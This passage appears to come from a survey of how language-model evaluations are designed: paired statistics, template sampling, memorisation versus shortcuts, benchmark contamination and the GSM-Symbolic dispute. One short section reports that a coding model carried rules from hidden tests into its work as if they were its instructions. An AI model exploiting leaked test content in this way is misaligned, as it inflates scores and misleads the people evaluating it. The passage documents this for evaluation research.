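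McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only those 18 stories. If neither wording is harder for the model, each story is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4. It is about 0.03, so chance alone would rarely produce such a split. With two separate sets of 100 stories and the same accuracies, a standard comparison would give a larger p-value, about 0.08, because one set might contain easier families.

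The test does not measure how often the wording changes the result. Suppose the model were right on 24 stories only in wording A and on 14 only in wording B. The gap would still be 10 points, but the p-value would rise to about 0.14, even though more than twice as many stories as before would depend on the wording. With 19 stories on each side, the gap would be zero and the test would show no difference, although the result changed for 38 stories out of 100. Researchers therefore also need to measure consistency.

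Pashby used the paired gap to compare his family problems in ordinary and invented words. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 32 of the 500 problems only in ordinary words and 5 only in invented words, a gap of 5.4 points with a p-value of about 0.000007. Both versions had the same family, question and answer, so these can't explain the gap. However, the version with invented words was longer because it included definitions, and its facts could come in a different order, so pairing doesn't rule out length or order as a cause.

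### Allowing for guesses and one-sided answers

The same drop in accuracy means more when guessing is easy. If a model falls from 90% to 70% with two possible answers, it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. With 22 answers, where guessing gives only 4.5%, it has lost less than a quarter. A *retention score* takes this into account:

R = 100 × (accuracy on changed text − chance) / (accuracy on original text − chance)

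R is 50 in the two-answer case and about 77 with 22 answers. R becomes unstable when the original accuracy is close to chance. With two answers, a drop in accuracy from 55% to 52% gives an R of 40, while a drop to 53% gives an R of 60.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) applies retention scores to more drastic changes than rewording, such as deleting every noun. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that damaged text can push a model towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI examples with the nouns removed, compared with 52% for the original text.

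A model's scores for the possible answers may still contain useful information when one answer almost always wins. Suppose a change of wording raises the score for "grandfather" in every story:

| Right answer | Score for "grandfather" | Score for "uncle" | Recentred scores | Recentred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 5 | 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | grandfather |
| uncle | 4 | 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | uncle |

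The model answers "grandfather" both times, though by a smaller margin when the right answer is "uncle". *Recentring* subtracts each answer's average score over all the stories, here 4.5 for "grandfather" and 1.5 for "uncle", and picks the answer with the highest remaining score. This removes the general bias towards "grandfather" and makes both answers right. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recentring raised R on MultiNLI without nouns from 22 to 49.

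The higher figure measures how well the scores still distinguish between examples, but a user would get the uncorrected answers. Recentring can distort the result if one answer is right more often, because it then removes a justified preference. It also requires the scores, which some developers do not provide.

### Templates are a sample too

The templates in a test are only a few of the ways to tell a story. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With eight randomly chosen templates, its average accuracy has a standard error (the typical distance from the average over all possible templates) of 5/√8, or about 1.8 points. Generating more stories from the same eight templates won't reduce this error, but using 32 templates would halve it.

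With eight templates, 1,000 different stories in each, and 80% accuracy, the usual formula treats the test as 8,000 independent answers and gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.9 points. If the conclusion is meant to cover new templates, the margin is about ±4 points, and a researcher who relies on the smaller figure will be overconfident.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at a task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter tests many people on a few of each and finds that they do better with the nouns. Another uses different words and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant and would hold up with new participants, yet neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.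 In extreme cases simulated by Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Ball and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in GPT-4. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 20 fruit names, using 500 random lists for each wording. Accuracy was 48.2% when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. The usual margin of error for the lower figure is about ±4 points, far too small to include the higher one. GPT-4 is an old model, so little can be inferred about current models from these figures, but for any model, a margin of error calculated from one wording doesn't account for differences between wordings.

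Much of the research on prompts concerns the instructions and layout around a question rather than the question itself. Sclar and colleagues (2024) reported that format changes that kept the meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 points, as Faghih and colleagues recount. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing models with many paraphrases of each instruction and using different summary scores for different purposes. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 types of prompt on ten models that handle both images and text, and found accuracy deviations of up to 15%.

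The gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts in such a study depends partly on how many prompts the researchers tried. If accuracy across prompts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap is about 10 points with four prompts and 14 with eight. The scoring procedure can also widen the gap. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 small models, excludes format changes from its best-to-worst gap because on one benchmark their effect came from an interaction with the scoring procedure.

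The standard deviation does not grow with the number of prompts in this way. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) converts the average standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases into a logarithmic consistency score. A score of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and each increase of 1 in the score halves the standard deviation.

Rewording questions changes individual answers more than it changes the ranking of models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions in six wordings. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions received at least two different answers, yet the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Models with similar scores can still change places, so a ranking based on one wording is least reliable for them.

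Researchers can use a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that estimates how much of the variation in answers comes from each of several sources. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variation among prompts, models and repeated answers to the same prompt. With only one answer per prompt, random variation can look like an effect of the wording.

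Held-out templates may also be harder than the familiar ones. If accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between eight familiar and eight held-out templates has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily occur even if novelty made no difference. This was less of a problem in Levy and colleagues' experiment on question wording, which held out one template for each of 120 relations. With fewer templates, researchers can train one network on each half of the templates and test both networks on all of them. Each template is then familiar to one network and new to the other, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

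## Memorised items and learned shortcuts

A model may lose accuracy on reworded stories because it has stored the original stories and their answers, even if it doesn't rely on any general pattern in their wording. *Memorisation* means that the model gets a particular item right because that item or a near copy was in its training data. A shortcut is a general rule, so it also works on items the model has never processed. *Contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data, makes memorisation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

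Suppose two networks train on the same family stories, in which "had promised her son" always goes with "grandfather". One mostly memorises the stories and the other mostly learns the phrase. The invented figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test story | Memorising network | Shortcut network |
|---|---|---|
| From the training data, unchanged | 95 | 95 |
| From the training data, reworded without the phrase | 55 | 55 |
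| New, with the phrase | 55 | 95 |
| New, without the phrase | 55 | 55 |

Rewording the training stories lowers both networks' scores by 40 points, but testing them on new stories that contain the cue phrase can tell them apart. A network that has memorised items should do better on those in its training data, whether or not they contain the phrase, while one that has learned a shortcut should do better on any items that contain the phrase, including unseen ones. A real model may do some of both.

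### Sentences without their nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested these predictions in November 2026 on premise-hypothesis pairs from natural language inference. They removed all words of one class, such as nouns, which turns "Jim drove his daughter Alice to the station" into "drove his to the". Earlier work had found that fine-tuned models kept much of their accuracy on pairs altered this way, although people found many of them difficult or impossible to label.

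The researchers compared eight large language models with fine-tuned encoders, smaller models like BERT. They used MultiNLI, which has many annotation artefacts, and ANLI, a 2020 dataset that has fewer because its creators asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. The table shows the retention score, the percentage of above-chance performance that each system kept without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three parts.

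| System | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned encoder) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning model) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. RoBERTa shows the same contrast between datasets, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute its robustness to what it learned from MultiNLI's training examples, not to having seen the test items. The language models' results therefore need not mean that they recognised MultiNLI items without the nouns, even though the dataset is old and widely copied.

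They then looked for signs of contamination in three ways. First, they hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with sentence pairs, it found the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but the word often occurred in the other sentence, so these rates are weak evidence of memorisation. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and the model recovered words from ANLI nearly as often as from MultiNLI.

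They also measured the probability the models assigned to the rarest words in each item, and searched the published training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact matches. They found the premises of over 70% of the items in two of ANLI's three parts, compared with 21% for MultiNLI. The OLMo models had therefore probably been trained on more of ANLI's source text, which is mostly from Wikipedia, than MultiNLI's, but they were less robust on ANLI.

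Within each dataset, items with a matching premise were no more robust than the others. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction. About 4 such differences would be expected by chance if the comparisons were independent.

This is fairly weak evidence against memorisation, because finding a premise in the training text doesn't mean that the whole item was there. The researchers found too few of the hypotheses there to compare seen and unseen ones. Their search also missed paraphrased copies, and OLMo's training text is only a stand-in for the unpublished training data of Qwen3.8 and Muse Glimmer. The researchers note that they have not shown the benchmarks to be absent from training.

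### Items that no model had seen

New items avoid most of these difficulties. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The researchers also paired sentences from the first and current versions of new articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers. Discarding disagreements and flagged items left 368 items: 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 without its cues and 52 pairs from article revisions.

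Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on items in the MultiNLI style (50% to 75%) than on items without that style's cues (37% to 57%). If robustness came from memorised items, the style should have made no difference.

The researchers also kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed function words such as "not", "no" and "never". This reversed the order, and the seven models they tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. We would expect this if the models had been using the function words as cues.

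However, the two kinds of item also differ in other ways. For example, the hypotheses without cues are longer, so they may contain more useful nouns and verbs. Comparing only the MultiNLI-style items avoids this problem. When nouns were removed, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. Most items had only one human labeller, and none of the labellers were native English speakers, so the direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their exact size.

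On MultiNLI itself, the evidence for shortcuts is more mixed. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items that the classifier could solve, but it lost more on them when function words were removed. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen3.8 showed the same pattern, whereas GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable items when nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that GPT-4o and the other models they accessed online had memorised parts of MultiNLI.

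Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the exception in the main comparison, keeping nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. The researchers urge caution because this was a single model tested on 400 items per task, and it returned no answer scores that could be used to correct for a bias towards one answer. On the new items, Grok behaved more like the other models, keeping 50% in MultiNLI's style and 42% without its cues. The main comparison is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models avoid such shortcuts.

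A model can also be robust because it already knows the answer. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after the researchers removed the evidence passages. A simple classifier found no useful cues in the questions, and the researchers found no sign of memorisation, so they think the models relied on biomedical knowledge.

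All of these experiments used sentence pairs or short passages, not stories in which a solver must chain relations. They also removed words rather than replacing them, as a rewording would. The results support the distinction between memorisation and shortcuts but don't show which a model uses on family stories.

The new items also don't show how models that nobody had deliberately fine-tuned on MultiNLI came to rely on its cues. Their pre-training text may have included MultiNLI's *training* examples. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this task contamination and compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The next question is new to both, but the second model may answer it by following a familiar pattern. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also counts new items with an over-familiar structure as a type of contamination. By that definition,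 some shortcuts are contamination too, and the disagreement is partly about terminology. The predictions still differ, because only memorisation of an item requires that item or a near copy to have been in the training data.

### Learning the puzzles by heart

In the Talman study, nobody knew exactly what the language models had seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, controlled this by fine-tuning models on puzzles they had generated themselves. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Here is a small example:

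> Alice: "We are both knaves." Bob: "Alice is a knave."

Alice can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. So she is a knave, and since her statement is false, Bob must be a knight. If Alice instead says "At least one of us is a knave", she is the knight and Bob is the knave. A model that had memorised the original answer would get both people wrong.

Xie and colleagues made small changes of this kind to the logic, as well as changes to the language, such as new names or a new order of statements. They then calculated a memorisation score:

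memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and then solves 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Multiplying by accuracy prevents a model that fails everything from getting a high score.

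A high score alone doesn't prove memorisation. The phrase system would get the maximum score of 1 without having memorised any of the stories, because it would solve every new version of the station story and fail every time "daughter" became "sister". Xie and colleagues also compared training puzzles with test puzzles. The models generally scored higher on the training puzzles, which a shortcut that works equally well on both would not explain.

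Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of people. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changing a puzzle's logic generally reduced performance more than changing its language.

In one of the language changes, the researchers redefined knights as liars, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models associated knights with honesty. This is prior knowledge overriding the text, as in the royal family example. The score counts it as memorisation, even though the models needn't have memorised any particular puzzle.

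Memorisation and generalisation also grew together. As fine-tuning continued, the models solved more training puzzles and their memorisation scores rose, but they failed a smaller share of the solved puzzles when those puzzles were changed. As a hypothetical example, if a model first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 24 of those 40 after they are changed, then later solves all 100 and fails 40 after they are changed, its memorisation score rises from 0.24 to 0.40, while its failure rate among solved puzzles falls from 60% to 40%.

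The models also improved on puzzles they had never seen, including puzzles with more or fewer people than the training puzzles. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. It also solved about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles, which it could not have done by recalling answers to eight-person ones.

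Llama 3 8B's test accuracy improved even when it was fine-tuned only on answers that were at least partly wrong, perhaps because those answers still identified some people correctly. GPT-4o mini didn't benefit from this kind of training.

The two models are now old, and even at the time a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, solved 86% of eight-person puzzles, while the best of the 17 other models solved 11%. The more lasting result is that a model that shows evidence of memorisation may also use a general method.

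### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

Researchers can also replace the items with new ones in the same style. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

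The comparison depends on the new problems being no harder than the old ones. Given four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, people identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, they solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate GSM8K or its likely use in training, also did about equally well on both sets.

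In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that some models scored up to 13% lower on the new problems. A later version of the paper puts the largest drop at 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models scored lower fairly consistently, while the leading models' scores hardly fell.

These drops are better evidence of memorisation than a drop after rewording would be, because the new problems share the old ones' style and probably many of their cues. A shortcut based on that style should still work on the new problems. For the same reason, the leading models' stable scores don't rule out shortcuts.

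Memorised items can't explain all of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. One model with a particularly large drop didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

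They also found that models with large drops could still solve many new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it got over half of GSM1k right. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear drop. The company seems unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination, so the researchers suspect it was good enough to solve the problems whether or not it had seen them.

### Models that complete the test

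Contamination can also distort conclusions about how to train reasoning models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that reinforcement learning made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark, and let it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

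On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly. This suggests that it had memorised much of MATH-500 rather than just learning to guess how mathematics problems end.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, but random rewards did not. The researchers conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500.

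The completions are strong evidence of memorisation, but the explanation of the random-reward results is less certain. The arithmetic problems were bare expressions, unlike the varied problems in MATH-500, and were scored with a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from the model learning the expected answer format. A set of new problems in MATH-500's style would have been a closer comparison.

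More recent models also reproduce test items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four *base models*, which have been pre-trained but not trained further for conversation or reasoning. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question and the right answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

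Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test this way, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. It also reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the benchmark's own solutions and, in one case, a spelling mistake. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is severe, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

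A model can match a benchmark item exactly without having memorised it. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model can write the second sentence of a pair by altering the first, so Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

They also describe work by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a model that carries out programming tasks. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. The edited task exposed memorisation because the model's error matched a specific rule in the hidden tests, which a wrong answer alone would not have shown.

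### Measuring exposure separately

Accuracy can drop after rewording because the model had memorised the original or because a shortcut no longer works, so researchers have to check separately whether the model has seen the items. The age of the items gives a rough indication. *AlgoBench* (2026) tests GPT-4o on programming problems from different years and on altered versions of the same problems. Accuracy on the originals fell from 82.4% for problems from 2020 to 63.8% for problems from 2024, and the gap between originals and altered versions shrank from 38.2 to 23.1 points.

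Subtracting these gaps gives accuracies of 44.2% and 40.7% on the altered versions, so a problem's age made much less difference after it was altered. This is consistent with GPT-4o having memorised more of the older problems. But accuracy still fell by 23.1 points when the newest problems were altered. The alterations may have made the problems harder or disrupted shortcuts that GPT-4o relied on.

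Searching the training data for exact copies can miss the same problem in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that such *semantic duplicates* were widespread in the training data of OLMo 3, although its developers had tried to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, by up to 22 points, but did not raise it on a control benchmark. Training on a realistic number of duplicates also improved accuracy on MuSR items that had not been duplicated. Even a reworded test story may therefore have an equivalent in the model's training data.

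When training data are secret, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a benchmark, and further training can make this harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) contaminates models by training them on half of a benchmark's questions, then tests whether ten detection methods can distinguish that half from the rest. It concludes that reinforcement learning conceals contamination, so a negative result from such methods is weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen the test.

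For a pre-trained model, it is safer to write new stories after its training has ended and then reword those. If the model does well on the new stories but worse on the rewordings, the difference can't be due to memorising the originals.

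## The same problem in new words

Many tests of large language models change how the problems in an existing benchmark are presented. The best-known example uses school mathematics problems, although it changes numbers as well as words.

### School problems as templates

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 14 bouncy balls. The template replaces the numbers with slots, each with a range of allowed values. Other slots hold the names of people, foods, places or currencies. Conditions on the slots ensure, for example, that the answer is a whole number.

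The researchers filled each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems. They checked ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved. They tested 25 models, using a prompt that contained eight solved problems and asked for step-by-step working.

Scores varied from set to set. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini did about 15 percentage points better on its best set than on its worst, and Google's Gemma 2 9B had a gap of more than 12 points. Most models also did worse on the new problems than on the originals. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets.

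| Model | Original 100 problems | New problems (average) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |

When the researchers changed only the names, the models' average scores stayed much closer to their scores on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered the averages and widened the spread of scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models' training data might have included some of the original problems. They also hypothesized more broadly that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

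We can learn little about reliance on wording from these results, because each template keeps its sentences. Changing only the names is a very mild invariance test. Even the phrase system can handle replacing Jim with Frank in the station story. Changing the numbers changes the arithmetic and the right answer, so a model may fail because it makes a mistake in a harder sum or because it memorised the original answer, neither of which involves relying on a sentence pattern.

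The researchers also made problems harder by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate falls after 10 minutes. A harder version adds another rate cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Phi-3.5-mini's average fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one extra clause and 44.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed between 92% and 96%. The extra clauses require extra calculations, so these drops can't be attributed to wording either.

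### The dispute over the drops

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance explains the variation in scores between problem sets. If Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of solving any problem, whatever the names and numbers, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.4 points.

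Chance would also produce a gap of about 15 points between the model's best and worst sets. The expected gap among 50 draws from a bell curve is about 4.5 standard deviations, or about 15 points here. Chance variation also grows as accuracy falls toward 50%, so scores should spread out on harder problems even if the model's method stays the same.

Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's score on the originals with its average on the new problems. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. When the researchers analyzed seven models from different families together, the p-value was 0.047 or 0.078, depending on which model they chose from each family. They call this weak evidence of an overall drop.

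Two of the four significant results depend on questionable figures in the original study. Two versions of Gemma 7B scored 50% and 33% on the original problems, but both averaged 25.6% on the new ones. Two versions of Llama 3 8B scored 61% and 74% on the originals, and both averaged 74.6% on the new ones. In each pair, one of the matching averages may be a copying error.

However, these comparisons could easily miss a real drop. A score of 88% on only 100 original problems has a margin of error of about 6 points. Ivanova and colleagues also had no results for individual problems, so they couldn't run the more sensitive test of comparing each problem with its own variants.

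They also point out that the new problems may involve harder arithmetic. The template for the toy problem allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't reproduce the original problem with 62 toys and 14 balls. From tests of simple addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right about 82% of the time with these ranges and 87% with smaller numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, however, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

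Arithmetic probably explains less of the drop for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the calculations from its answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the reported drop is about 8.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject treating answers like coin tosses. In their view, changing only the names in a problem should not affect whether a model solves it, because the result should depend on whether the model has understood the problem. They report that Gemma 2 9B was not consistent in this way.

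This is a reasonable argument for measuring consistency, since the steady and erratic models described earlier had the same average accuracy but very different answer patterns. It supports the claim that some answers change with the names, but a model can be inconsistent without being less accurate on new problems. To show that accuracy fell, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact, which makes the drops look more certain than they are.

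Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and analysed the results problem by problem, using a mixed-effects model that allows each template to have its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change in accuracy, before correction for running 20 tests. Chance alone would produce about one significant result if no model's accuracy had really changed. The other twelve may have had drops too small to detect with 100 original problems.

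Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This is consistent with arithmetic causing part of the drop, although those four models may still have a smaller drop that the test didn't detect.

Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with different prompts. One kept the eight example problems but reworded their solutions, and another asked for a short Python program that a computer would run to get the answer. For Phi-2, the change remained significant when the solutions were in ordinary language but disappeared with the programs, which suggests that the model had trouble with the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral showed a significant change only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers did not account for it. The researchers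 think these two models relied on patterns from their training data.

Llama 3 8B became much less accurate with the reworded example solutions and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem. They can't rule out that the other models were also reacting to the format, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate reliance on learned solutions from sensitivity to the prompt.

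All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the official template problems. The post treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to leave much room for improvement. It mainly tests the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing names or numbers. No GSM-Symbolic scores seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o's average was already within 0.1 points of its original score in 2024, so any drop in stronger models would probably be hard to detect with these problems.

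### Rewriting the questions that models got wrong

A test of wording alone must change the sentences but keep the numbers. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) did this in *Syntactic Blind Spots* with questions that models had answered incorrectly. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and three other sets of school mathematics problems.

For each failed question, a program identified which words depended on which others, such as a verb and its subject. It then found the question with the most similar sentence structure among those the same model had answered correctly. Given both questions, LLaMA 3 8B rewrote the failed one in the pattern of the successful one. The researchers then gave the rewritten question to the model that had failed.

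In one problem, Roger has 68 dollars and buys a game for 47, and the task is to find how many 7-dollar toys he can still afford. In the original, the purchase is in an "if" clause at the start of the question. In the rewritten version, it is in a separate sentence before the question: "He spends 47 dollars on a new game". Mistral 7B got the original wrong but answered the rewritten version correctly.

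The table shows the results for GSM8K. The numbers of failed questions and the shares repaired follow from the published accuracies and counts.

| Model | Original accuracy | Failed questions | Repaired questions | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 37.8% | 821 | 109 | 13% |
| Granite 7B | 24.0% | 1,002 | 154 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 682 | 151 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5% | 204 | 57 | 28% |
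| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.4% | 324 | 103 | 32% |

The models repaired 19% to 23% of their failures on SVAMP and 22% to 27% on ASDiv, two of the other collections. On MultiArith, the share ranged from 17% for Qwen (2 of 12 failures) to 68% for LLaMA (15 of 22), but both percentages are based on very few questions.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that many errors come from unfamiliar sentence structure rather than a lack of mathematical ability. The models always output their most probable next word, so the corrected answers probably resulted from something in the new text rather than random variation between attempts.

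But the simpler structure may not have caused the improvement. The researchers reworded only the failed questions, so the number of right answers could go up but not down. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, however simply or complicatedly it is worded. On 100 problems, it solves 80 and fails 20. If all 100 are reworded, it should solve about 16 of the 20 it had failed and fail about 16 of the 80 it had solved, leaving its accuracy unchanged. If only the failures are reworded, its accuracy seems to rise from 80% to about 96%.

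To find out whether simple sentences help, the researchers would have to rewrite the questions the model answered correctly too. They could also rewrite some of the questions it got wrong, using a different but equally complicated sentence pattern. If that corrected as many answers as simplifying did, the benefit would come from getting another attempt, not from simplicity.

The rewriting could also change more than sentence structure. In a problem about buying circus tickets for Rachel's birthday, the new version leaves out most of the story, including how the family came to be at the circus. This shortens the question and removes details the model doesn't need. LLaMA could also have changed a fact or done part of the reasoning while rewriting. One person checked ten pairs and judged that all kept their meaning. However, the models had answered all ten rewritten questions correctly, so the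 sample gives little idea of how accurate the rewriting was overall.

Williamson and colleagues also compared the complexity of the questions that models got right and wrong. Their score is based on *dependency locality theory*, an account of why some sentences are hard for people to process. The score depends on how many nouns, names, numbers and verbs are in the text, how many of these stand between related words, and how many grammatical expectations a reader has to keep in mind.

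On GSM8K, the average complexity score was between 22.2 and 23.9 for questions the models got right and between 25.4 and 29.0 for those they got wrong. The difference was statistically significant for all five models on GSM8K, four on SVAMP, three on ASDiv and only one on MultiArith. On MultiArith, three models had slightly higher averages for the questions they got right. The researchers compared these averages but did not report a correlation coefficient, so the figures don't show how well complexity predicts failure on individual questions.

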